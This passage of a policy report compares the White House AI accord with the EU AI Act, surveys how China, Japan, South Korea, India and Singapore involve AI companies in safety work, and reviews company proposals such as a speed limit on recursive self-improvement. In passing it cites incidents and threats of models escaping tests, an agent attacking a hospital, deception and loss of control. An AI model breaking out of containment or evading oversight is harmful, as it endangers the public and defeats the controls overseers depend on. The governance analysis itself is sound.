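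The order of the steps also causes difficulties. Companies hire the auditor a month before they need to have standards for their controls, so at first the auditor will have little to measure against. The board committee is supposed to review compliance by the day those standards are due, probably without an audit to read. Even that meeting is only a goal, since the White House said the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

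Still, the dates make the accord much easier to track than it was in September. By early January, journalists will be able to ask six companies to name their auditors, and any company that cannot will have missed a deadline it agreed to a month earlier. Three of the five items come due within four weeks of the meeting, which is quick for large companies. However, some of the companies already had safety teams and outside evaluators, and may need to do little more than give them new titles.

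### Scope, verification, publicity and sanctions

Several companies belong to only one of the two arrangements:

| Company | EU code | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | All three chapters | Signed |
| xAI | Safety and security chapter only | Signed |
| Meta, Nvidia | Not signed | Signed |
| Amazon, Microsoft | All three chapters | Not signed |

Signing the code has a different effect from signing the accord. Meta must obey the AI Act for any general-purpose model it places on the EU market, whether or not it signs the code. Amazon and Microsoft have no obligations under the accord. If a developer outside the six builds a more dangerous model than any of theirs, the accord will not apply to it unless it chooses to sign.

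The accord is broader than the AI Act in one respect, because it expressly covers training. Its first layer should therefore prevent failures such as a model breaking out of a test. Incidents of this kind worried both governments most, but the accord is voluntary and has no penalties for them. The AI Act has more legal force, but companies can dispute whether such incidents fall under the regulator's authority.

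| | EU AI Act and code | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Every provider on the EU market, with the strictest duties for models with systemic risk | Six companies, during training and deployment |
| Verification | Company tests, outside evaluators in most cases, and an AI Office that can demand documents and access | Internal team, external auditor and board committee |
| Publicity | Training-data summaries, plus shortened frameworks and model reports where needed | The text and its deadlines; no announced duty to publish audits |
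| Sanctions | Orders, withdrawal from the market, fines of up to 3% of turnover | None |

Verification under the accord and the Act differs mainly in who receives the findings. Under the accord, an auditor who finds a serious weakness reports it to the company's board. The directors may act on it, since a disaster would ruin the company, but they also answer to shareholders who want the next model on sale. Under the Act, the AI Office can obtain a similar finding and force the company to respond. In practice the difference is smaller, because the Office has so far relied on documents that companies write and has announced no evaluation of its own.

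The US government has other ways to learn about these models. In June 2026 it asked companies to allow up to 30 days of government assessment before a release (Cameron 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). CAISI also has its own testing agreements. The accord does not connect its auditors to this government work, so an official who tests a model for cyber risks may never see what the company's auditor found about the controls around it.

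The public learns little from either arrangement. In Europe, people can at least read a summary of the training data and, where a company publishes them, short versions of its safety documents. For the accord, the public knows only the promises and the dates. The six companies could publish even a one-page opinion from each auditor, as listed companies do with their accounts. This would cost them little and let the public see whether the third layer exists in practice.

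### What each adds to international cooperation

The European rules affect other countries because developers usually build one model for many markets. If Anthropic or Mistral AI improves a safeguard to justify its model report in Brussels, customers in Brazil or Kenya will often get the same safeguard. Other governments can also ask for the same documents. A company that has already written a framework and a model report for the AI Office would find it hard to argue that South Korea was asking too much by requesting them.

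But those benefits depend on the company's choices. The full reports are confidential, and no foreign government has a right to see them. A developer can give European users stronger protection than everyone else, or keep its most capable model out of Europe. If the Commission ever recalls a model, the recall will end its sale only in the EU.

The EU wants an international agreement as well as its own law. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that Virkkunen promised to keep seeking one despite American resistance, and that the EU backed Finland and Norway's initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety. She has since named the G7, the G20 and the UN as places to pursue an agreement, arguing that incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face often cross borders.

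The American government has taken the opposite position. At the New Delhi summit in February, its delegation spoke of the "rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The accord fits that policy because it doesn't require a treaty, foreign inspectors or a vote in Congress. A serious argument for this approach is that it is faster. All six companies have their headquarters in the United States, and their executives agreed to dates about nine weeks after signing. The EU took more than five years to get from the first draft of the AI Act to its first formal questions. A negotiation that included China would probably be no faster, and the models will keep improving in the meantime.

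Speed would be a better argument if the accord delivered something other countries could rely on. A well-run internal team in California does protect people elsewhere, because an agent that escapes from a test can attack a hospital in any country. But a foreign government can't read the audits, has no seat on the task force, and has nobody to complain to if a company misses a deadline. It has to trust the companies and an administration that does not want to be bound by others. Acting at home also doesn't prevent anyone from negotiating abroad. The United States agreed to plan an incident channel with China in the same month it signed the accord.

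The auditors could link the two systems without any new agreement. The European code already calls for outside evaluators to help assess a model and for their findings to appear in the model report. If the six companies hire auditors qualified for this work, four of them could send the results to the AI Office under the code, and Meta and Nvidia could use the results to show that they comply with the Act by other means. American auditors would then produce evidence for a regulator with the power to act on it. A company that objected would have to explain why an audit it considered fit for its own board should not go to the authorities in a market where it sells the same model.

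## Participation in China, Japan, South Korea, India and Singapore

The EU's AI Act covers Asian developers only for models they place on the European market, and all six companies in the White House accord are American. What Asian companies do about AI risk therefore depends mostly on their own governments. These governments involve companies in very different ways, from a pledge backed by a Chinese ministry to shared testing tools in Singapore.

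### China's safety commitments

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent among the signatories. DeepSeek also signed, a month before one of its models made it famous abroad. Singer (2025) argues in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the Seoul commitments probably inspired the Chinese text directly, because the two contain similar promises and some identical wording.

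The AI Industry Alliance of China (AIIA), an industry group that works under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), led the effort. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the same ministry, announced the commitments. No law required companies to sign, but a Chinese company would probably find it harder to refuse a group close to MIIT than to decline an invitation from a foreign government.

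In 2019 and 2020, the alliance's working groups, under CAICT officials, wrote recommendations and a joint pledge on industry self-discipline. According to Singer, these became the basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Companies therefore had good reason to see the 2024 commitments as a hint of future regulation.

| Subject | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Chinese commitments, December 2024 |
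|---|---|---|
| Organiser | British and South Korean governments | Industry alliance under MIIT's guidance |
| Risk thresholds | Each company sets and explains its own | No comparable promise |
| Stopping | No development or deployment if a risk stays above the threshold | No comparable promise |
| Testing | Risk assessment before deployment, with red-teaming among the best practices | Red-teaming to find severe threats |
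| Internal governance | Roles, responsibilities and resources | Teams for safety and risk management |
| Transparency | Capabilities, limitations and a published safety framework | Capabilities, limitations and risks |
| Security | Protection of unreleased weights and against insiders | Broader measures for data and infrastructure |
| Open-source models | No separate clause | Appropriate safety measures |
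| Research | Research on the risks to society | Research on the safety of advanced systems |

The biggest difference is that the Chinese text has no thresholds. If testers find that a new model can guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus, a Seoul signatory has to compare that result with a limit it has already set, and hold the model back if no safeguard is good enough. A company that signed only the Chinese text has promised to look for the danger but has not agreed when it must stop. Singer suggests that red lines may have seemed too restrictive to the Chinese government, which wanted AI to help the economy and was still dealing with the effects of its earlier crackdown on technology companies.

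The Chinese text is stronger on open-source models, which matters because DeepSeek, Alibaba and others have published the weights of some of their best models. "Appropriate" measures could mean almost anything, but the clause at least covers how these companies release their models.

AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes a second version of the commitments, from the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, which puts slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. It finds DeepSeek's absence from this version conspicuous. That may be unfair, because the 2025 text was arguably a plan for the alliance's future work, and DeepSeek and other companies had just published accounts of how they were carrying out the original promises.

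In early February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed separate commitments on the safety of AI agents. The alliance also led this effort, according to *AI Safety in China #26*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety. Soon afterwards, OpenClaw, an AI agent that people can run themselves, spread rapidly in China, and several government agencies issued warnings about it. The alliance then collected good practices from cloud providers and ran security tests.

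### The three Chinese companies on the Seoul list

The hosts of the Seoul summit approached several Chinese companies beforehand, but only Zhipu AI signed in time. MiniMax and 01.AI later joined the list. MLex (2025) noticed the additional Chinese names in a British government update on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. Singer had hoped Paris would bring in many more Chinese developers. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent did not join.

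Each Seoul signatory was supposed to publish a safety framework by that summit. AI Frontiers found in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled their commitments, though it also called compliance elsewhere patchy. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI were publishing and updating frameworks as legal deadlines approached. None of the three Chinese signatories appears to have published the thresholds it promised in Seoul.

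MiniMax and Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, publish some safety information in their stock-listing documents, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25*. These documents are a fairly good source because investors can usually expect them to be accurate. But they describe risks to shareholders, so they are a poor substitute for a policy on when to hold back a dangerous model. In September 2026, Concordia AI also reported a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Releasing a model in stages can give its developer time to find problems before everyone has it.

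The best-known Chinese framework came from Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory that had not signed the Seoul commitments. The lab published it with Concordia AI in July 2025, along with the results of its own tests for frontier risks. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), notes that the framework requires tests for extreme risks before release. A commercial developer could adopt much of the framework instead of writing its own from scratch.

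### Registration, standards and state tests

In some respects, Chinese law already requires more of companies than the voluntary commitments do. Since 2023, developers have had to register the chatbots and image generators they offer to the public. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, a review of 2024, counted 302 registered systems by the end of that year and compared the process to licensing. Registration covers content, discrimination and other domestic concerns, so a registered model has not necessarily been tested for whether it could help with biological weapons.

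Chinese standards use one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, and they include political security. The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) found that ten of the 17 companies behind the commitments had contributed to national standards that took effect in November 2025. A body involved in the drafting provided sample questions to test whether a model treats human rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power. A foreign regulator would have to separate results on such questions from those on cyberattacks or weapons before it could use them.

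Companies also help write other standards. In December 2024, MIIT set up a 41-member AI standards committee that includes people from Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, Alibaba and SenseTime, according to MLex's *China's MIIT forms AI-standardization committee with industry leaders* (2024). The committee's subjects include testing, large models and AI risk.

The main safety standards come from a different body, TC260, whose AI Safety Governance Framework is a general guide to risks and countermeasures. TC260 first published the framework in 2024 and had reached version 3.0 by September 2026. In March 2026 it created a working group for AI safety. The group's chair is Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, and its four vice-chairs come from state bodies that deal with cybersecurity, policing and industry policy. No company holds any of these posts. At the group's first meeting, Zhou proposed that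 countries explore recognising one another's evaluation results, which could mean that Chinese developers don't have to repeat tests abroad.

CAICT updated its safety benchmark in February 2026 to include deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse. In its early published results, agents on phones and other devices rarely produced harmful content but often failed to refuse unsafe tasks. CAICT has historically not named the systems it tests, so a government elsewhere can learn about common weaknesses but would need much more open results to learn which company's model has them.

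### The Shanghai conference and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Every July, Shanghai hosts the World AI Conference, where companies exhibit products and officials discuss governance. More than 1,100 companies took part in 2026, and the organisers expected the meeting to lead to $3.01 billion in deals (Shen and Zhang, 2026, *WAIC wraps up with $3.01 billion in expected deals*). Sixth Tone found that many Chinese companies there were more concerned with making AI cheaper to run than with building the most powerful model. For most exhibitors the meeting was mainly a trade fair, although governance was prominent in the forums and in President Xi Jinping's opening speech.

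China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the conference's 2025 meeting, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body with its headquarters in Shanghai. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia among the founders and reports that the organisation is outside the UN system.

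WAICO's members are countries, and its published aims include no formal role for companies. At the launch, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said AI could not be governed by "a handful of countries or a handful of companies". Companies could still have influence. Xi promised 5,000 places on AI training courses for developing countries over five years, and companies could supply the models and teachers. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* predicts that China's wider strategy will spread its technical standards to poorer countries. If so, engineers from Huawei or Alibaba who help draft a standard in Beijing could affect what a ministry in Ethiopia requires of its suppliers. WAICO is less than five months old and has no record to judge it by.

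### Unofficial dialogues

Experts from China and Western countries also meet without formally representing their governments. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted eight unofficial or semi-official dialogues since 2022, two of them on frontier safety. In February 2026, Concordia AI, two institutes at Tsinghua University, the Carnegie Endowment and two groups at Oxford held a workshop on AI-driven crises alongside the Munich Security Conference. Participants could discuss what each side would do if, for example, an AI system attacked a power grid, without an official having to defend a national position.

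Companies have joined some of these meetings, including one in Geneva in 2023 where staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere met Chinese experts. Such talks help people who may later need to call one another in an emergency, and participants can use them to test an idea before governments take it up. But participants usually cannot commit their employers to anything. The organisers also publish little, so outsiders have trouble telling whether a company changed its conduct afterwards.

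China has a more official contact point in the China AI Safety and Development Association, a group of leading Chinese institutions that serves as the counterpart to other countries' AI institutes. The group launched at the Paris summit in February 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thinks the government backs it mainly to take part in global discussions. The association is not a member of the international network of AI institutes, so Chinese developers have no way to take part as a group in the network's joint tests.

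### What narrows Chinese participation

US export controls keep the most advanced chips from Chinese developers. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* notes that the shortage makes it hard to serve users while training the next model. Thorough safety tests need the same chips, so they probably compete with training and serving users.

Security rules affect cooperation more directly. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List, so American companies need a licence to send it controlled technology. Published research is exempt, but a developer's lawyers might well object to a private exchange about how a safeguard works. The department also exempts some work on technical standards, so committees such as SC 42 are among the few places where engineers from listed Chinese companies can still discuss technical details with American competitors.

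Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* reported in July 2026 that China's Commerce Ministry had been discussing limits on foreign access to advanced models since June. Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu were involved in the discussions, and the options ranged from simple registration to keeping the best future models inside China.

The draft that followed on 16 October was milder. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Already public technology would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licences. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until the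 final list takes effect. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* concluded that this was "not the end of open weight".

Under the draft, a Chinese company could probably still let a foreign institute test a model over the internet, but it might need permission to hand over the weights of an unreleased model or technical documents about its safeguards. Clear rules for safety testing would help evaluators, and the draft is still open to change.

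China and its companies are also absent from the Paris Call of November 2026. MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI remain bound in principle by their Seoul promises, but no Chinese developer has accepted the Call's commitment to shutdown mechanisms during training and internal use. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of statements compiled by the American AI safety group MIRI, quotes Xi's call in July for early warning and emergency response systems, so the disagreement is not simply about whether such measures are needed. The planned US–China incident channel may therefore do more than another pledge to bring Chinese developers into international risk management.

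### Japan: guidance and a light law

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 sets no fines. It tells companies to cooperate with government measures and lets the government investigate harm to people's rights and give advice. In January 2026, for example, the Cabinet Office asked X to stop its chatbot Grok from making sexualised images of people without their consent. X restricted the feature that month, but regulators elsewhere that could impose fines were also pressing the company, so the case is weak evidence that a Japanese request works by itself.

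Most of Japan's detailed expectations for companies are in the AI Guidelines for Business, which the economy and communications ministries first issued in April 2024 after consulting companies and academics. The guidelines give separate advice to developers, firms that build services and business users. Developers of the most advanced systems are also supposed to follow the Hiroshima code, so a company can use the same internal procedures for its ministry and its OECD report. That helps explain why so many Japanese organisations report to the OECD.

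Japan's AI institute, which the government set up in February 2024, has published guides to evaluation and red-teaming and works with companies on testing in fields such as healthcare and robotics. The cooperation makes sense for both sides because the institute knows how to design tests and a hospital supplier, for example, knows which mistakes would harm a patient.

Foreign developers take part too. In October 2025 the American developer Anthropic signed a memorandum of cooperation with Japan's institute to work on evaluation methods and share information about trends in AI.

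This approach makes it easy for companies to talk to officials, because a frank answer is unlikely to lead to a fine. It also gives the government little leverage over a company that stops answering. Informal pressure may be enough for domestic firms that depend on good relations with their ministry, but a foreign developer with few staff in Tokyo has less to lose.

### South Korea: a contact person required by law

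South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. To make this workable, Article 36 requires large foreign AI companies without an address or office in the country to name a domestic representative.

정 and 이 (2026), in *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?* ("What does a domestic representative do?"), list four conditions, any one of which is enough:

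- total sales of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year;
- sales of at least 10 billion won from AI services in that year;
- an average of at least a million Korean users a day over the last three months of that year;
- an earlier fine under a particular provision of the Act.

The representative can be a person or a firm of any nationality with an address in South Korea, but should be able to communicate in Korean. The company registers the representative's contact details with the Ministry of Science and ICT and publishes them on a website. The representative submits the results of safety measures for the most advanced systems, asks the ministry whether a system counts as "high-impact", and supports the safety measures for high-impact systems, including by checking that the documents are accurate and up to date. If the representative breaks the law in this work, the company is responsible.

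The first of these tasks relates most directly to international AI risk. A developer whose system exceeds the law's computing threshold of 10^26 operations, the same as California's, has to identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life and tell the ministry what it has done. The South Korean government can therefore demand from a foreign developer some of the information that the Seoul commitments let companies share only with "trusted actors".

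Companies have been slow to register domestic representatives. 이나연 (2026) reported in *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐* ("Only Anthropic has registered a domestic representative") that Anthropic was the only company to have done so by 7 August. Google had applied and was correcting its paperwork, while OpenAI had not completed its registration. People in the industry thought companies saw little urgency because they already had working contacts with the ministry. Some may also have been waiting for a bill from May, which would require companies with a Korean subsidiary to choose that subsidiary first as their representative and to maintain a permanent line of contact.

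The ministry answered that informal contacts could not replace a registered representative, and it planned to meet the main foreign companies before the end of the year. It also said that a company with a local subsidiary still needs a representative if its foreign headquarters runs the service. This is sensible, since staff at a sales office in Seoul may know nothing about a model's safeguards.

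The penalty for failing to name a representative is unlikely to have made companies act sooner. The fine is 20 million won, whether it is the first offence or the third, which is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company with sales of 1 trillion won. The government had also promised not to impose fines for at least a year after the Act took effect. A registered contact is useful mainly in an emergency, when officials need to know whom to call, and a company that wants to sell to Korean public bodies has better reasons than the fine to provide one.

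Other South Korean laws contain similar duties. Lee (2026) reports in *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule* that the country's competition regulator wants large overseas platforms to name a representative for consumer disputes by 21 January 2027. OpenAI may therefore need one representative for AI safety and another for consumer disputes, unless it gives both jobs to the same person.

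The Basic Act's scope is still unclear. 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* ("How far does high-impact AI extend?"), reports criticism that companies cannot tell which duties apply to whom. There is also no good procedure for compensating people when an AI agent causes an accident. 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* ("AI legislation will start by amending existing laws"), reports that a presidential council decided in November to revise the Basic Act and other existing laws first rather than start again with a new law. Defence will have separate legislation.

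A company's local representative cannot secure access to a model that the company's home government withholds. In August Ha Jung-woo, the council's vice chairman and a former head of AI at Naver's cloud business, warned that US export controls on frontier models, such as those on Claude Mythos 5 in June, could return at any time, according to *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (Nam, 2026). Ha wants South Korea to keep building its own models. Domestic developers would give the government more reliable access, but it would need just as much information about the American and Chinese models that Koreans also use.

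### India: languages and voluntary cooperation

On 1 March 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told large platforms to get permission before offering under-tested AI models to the Indian public. It dropped the requirement on 15 March, after start-ups and investors objected. The ministry's governance guidelines of November 2025 rely mainly on existing laws and voluntary measures by companies, and recommend a national database of AI incidents.

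Under the IndiaAI Mission, the Indian government subsidises computing power for developers that work with it, and has chosen companies such as Sarvam AI to build models for Indian languages. The IndiaAI Safety Institute, announced in January 2025, works through partner universities, companies and research bodies. This spreads expertise widely, but a foreign developer may not find a single team with the equipment and authority to test an unreleased frontier model.

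India can help other countries most with multilingual evaluation, because a developer in San Francisco often lacks the Hindi or Telugu speakers needed to notice when a safeguard fails in those languages. Companies have begun to do some of this work themselves. In November 2025, OpenAI published IndQA, a set of 2,278 questions in 12 languages that 261 Indian experts helped to write. It measures knowledge of Indian culture and everyday life, so a good score is little evidence that a model resists misuse.

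Public tests could fill that gap. In 2025 the international network of AI institutes published an exercise that tested open-weight models from Mistral AI and Google in ten languages. These included the Indian language Telugu, although India was not a founding member of the network. The promises companies made in New Delhi about languages would be more useful if the companies let the Indian institute run similar tests on their closed models before release.

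### Singapore: shared testing tools

Singapore has no general AI law, and its government asks companies to help build tests. In 2023 the government released a testing toolkit, AI Verify, as open-source software and set up the AI Verify Foundation to develop it. Google, IBM and Microsoft were among the foundation's first leading members. Companies contribute code, staff time and experience from their own products.

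AI Verify was designed for older kinds of AI, such as systems that score loan applications. The foundation offers Project Moonshot for language models, which combines standard benchmarks with red-teaming tools. A bank in Nairobi can use it to attack its own chatbot with a prepared set of prompts and see which answers fail, without asking the developer or paying for a licence. The results depend heavily on the prompts, and a general toolkit will not contain the secret tests that specialists use to assess risks from biological weapons or advanced hacking.

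In 2025 the foundation and Singapore's media and technology regulator paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. They tested working applications, such as systems that summarise medical records or answer customers, and published the lessons. Testing the application matters because it can fail even if the underlying model did well in the developer's tests. For instance, a hospital's system may retrieve the wrong patient's file, an error the model's developer would never see.

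In late 2024 Singapore also organised a red-teaming challenge in which participants from nine Asian countries tested models for cultural bias in English and regional languages. Anthropic, Cohere and Meta took part with their models, alongside a Singaporean public research programme. Participants from China and India gave the companies local knowledge they would have had trouble finding on their own.

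Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, explained the policy at the New Delhi summit, arguing that small states need to invest in rigorous testing and cooperate on standards that work across borders, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. A country of six million people can offer a large developer a good, convenient test, even though it cannot make the developer redesign its model. The weakness is that companies choose whether to run the test and what to do about a poor result.

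### Invitations, contributions and benefits abroad

| Country | Who invites or obliges companies | What companies give | What reaches other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | MIIT through the industry alliance; regulators through registration | Pledges, registrations and experts for standards | Open models, standards and anonymous test results |
| Japan | Ministries and the AI institute | Comments on guidelines and help with tests | OECD reports and testing guides |
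| South Korea | Science ministry, under the Basic Act | A registered contact; safety results for the largest systems | An example of a legal duty that other countries could copy |
| India | IT ministry and the IndiaAI Mission | Models and data for Indian languages | Better language coverage, if companies publish their tests |
| Singapore | Media and technology regulator and the AI Verify Foundation | Code, staff time, models and applications to test | Free tools and published lessons |

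South Korea has the strongest formal authority over foreign companies, but other governments have no clear right to see what those companies report there. Singapore has almost no power to compel foreign companies, but its tools and findings are the easiest to use abroad. Japan falls between the two, because its light rules lead to public reports that nobody checks.

In the Chinese case, I worry more about how little safety information leaves the country with the models than about the absence of rules. Anyone in Brazil or Kenya can download a leading Chinese model, but the Chinese state's test results do not name it, and its developer may not have published any risk thresholds. The US and British institutes can test open models, as they did with Kimi K3, but most countries have no institute that could do the same.

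Singapore would be a good place to start closing that gap because it has working relations with both American and Chinese experts. MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI could let Singapore's institute test their next models through programming interfaces before release and publish the results under the companies' names. China's draft export rules would not restrict this kind of access, and the companies would not have to export any weights. The other Seoul signatories would then find it harder to argue that Chinese developers cannot be part of a common testing system.

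## Company proposals for international rules

A large AI developer may file documents in Brussels, register a contact in Seoul and sign a pledge in Paris, so it has good reason to care what governments agree with one another. Companies have no vote when governments negotiate, but they influence the negotiations by giving evidence, attending meetings, answering consultations, publishing their own proposals and lobbying.

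### How companies reach the negotiators

At the United Nations, company executives have mostly worked through advisory bodies. James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, co-chaired the 39-member body that in 2024 recommended a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI governance. Its members also included people from Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony. UN member states created both a year later. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity, so companies can send them evidence but cannot appoint a representative to the panel. Companies can speak at the Global Dialogue, but only governments can create obligations based on what they hear there.

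The UN Security Council can invite anyone it considers competent to supply information. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at its first meeting on AI in July 2023. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, spoke at another in December 2024.

Consultations give companies more influence over details. Nearly 1,000 participants took part in drafting the EU's code of practice, and model providers also had separate workshops with the experts in charge. Corporate Europe Observatory complained that civil society had no such access. Companies less often get a seat at a leaders' meeting, such as the one that produced the Paris Call, where a chief executive can object to a sentence before the host publishes it.

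Lobbying a home government is probably more effective than any of this, because that government has a vote. In 2023 two fairly small companies, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, argued against strict rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act. That November, the EU's three largest economies, Germany, France and Italy, took up the companies' position and proposed that developers of such models regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The European Parliament insisted on binding rules and largely won.

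### What the Call for Control asked of companies

Governments made their own requests in September 2026, in the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. The first list of signatories, on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland, had 20 countries and the European Commission. A day later, 21 countries had signed, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

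The leaders asked companies to write transparent safety protocols with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They asked governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to expertise. They also asked UN members to explore a new international institution, which could set standards, help verify compliance and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

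The Call cannot make testing mandatory by itself, but its wording on access is useful. It asks that evaluators get enough access to assess the risks. An evaluator who could not reach a conclusion after two days with a filtered model could therefore fairly say that the company had not met this request. The Seoul commitments and the Paris Call let companies decide what is "appropriate".

An institution that convenes states when a model crosses a threshold would depend on developers to report this, and the states would need a common way to measure whether the threshold had been crossed.

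Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed. Nearly all leading developers are based in those countries, so the signatories have little influence over companies beyond controlling access to their own markets.

No frontier developer appears to have responded to each point of the Call for Control. The companies that signed the Paris Call in November came closest, since it cites the Call for Control, but they did not promise mandatory testing or endorse a new institution.

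Altman and Amodei addressed the Security Council on 23 September, two days after the Call appeared. As Constantin (2026) recalls in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Altman told the Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. This was a smaller request than the 22 leaders' because states can adopt the same standards without letting anyone verify compliance. The audience was still difficult, since none of the Council's five permanent members, each of which can veto a resolution, had signed the Call.

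### The employees' letter and the September appeals

In July, more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies took the idea of deliberately slowing AI development to governments by signing an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Hsiao (2026), in *AI researchers urge international safeguards*, described the letter's aim as an international framework that could slow frontier development if the risks outpaced human oversight. The signatories were especially worried about automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors.

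The letter's 1,134 signatories asked the US government to support work on the tools for a slowdown, which is easier to accept than a slowdown itself. These tools would presumably include ways for one country to check that developers in another had slowed down, since neither country would want to slow down alone. The letter did not commit the signatories' employers to anything. The signatories still have some influence because they know how quickly the automation is advancing and their companies would have trouble replacing them.

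In June, Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions were far too slow for AI. On 12 September he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that day.

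Amodei's September plan had three steps. First, companies would take in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to employees'. Next, democratic governments and industry would govern the pace of development together. Finally, the United States would try to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. The last step contains a tension, because the United States would be asking China to cooperate while withholding the chips that Chinese developers want most. Chinese negotiators might reasonably ask whether the plan was meant to slow everyone or only China.

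### Amodei's plan for legislation

On 30 November Amodei proposed five principles for a law on frontier AI: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace frontier development. He rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) adds that he suggested giving the government power to block training or releases.

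The most original part is the speed limit, under which a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. If a company finished a model every 90 days, a 60-day wait would leave the new model only 30 days to work on its successor, and a 90-day wait would leave it none. Older models could continue to help, so the rule would slow self-improvement without stopping it.

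Anthropic itself adopted a wait of 14 days, which leaves 76 of the 90 days in the same example. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) cites a finding by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. Even if Anthropic used no AI help for 14 days, it would lose only about a week of progress, and help from older models would reduce that loss further.

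Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the offer hopelessly inadequate. He had compared the September plan to driving through thick fog near a precipice and slowing from 90 to 50 km/h. After reading about the 14-day wait, he thought slowing to 85 km/h would have been a more accurate comparison. Amodei presented the wait as an experiment that Anthropic might extend, but the company evidently thinks it would lose too much by following its own recommendation alone.

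Anthropic's other, more substantial measure was to postpone its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks to January. According to The Straits Times, the delay freed staff to work on security and monitoring, and they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in internal systems.

Amodei's plan concerns national legislation, but other governments would need to know whether a company was observing the wait, which applies entirely to internal work. Embedded evaluators could tell them, so the plan would be much more useful internationally if the law allowed evaluators to confirm compliance to foreign governments as well as to the US government.

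### Altman and Brockman's proposal for limits

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their proposal on the same day as Amodei's. They want AI developers to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

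Constantin pointed out that Altman and Brockman's 2026 proposal did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In May 2023, they and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested that the world would eventually need an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with the power to inspect AI systems and require audits. The 2026 proposal is better than the earlier one on what to measure, but much weaker on who should do the measuring.

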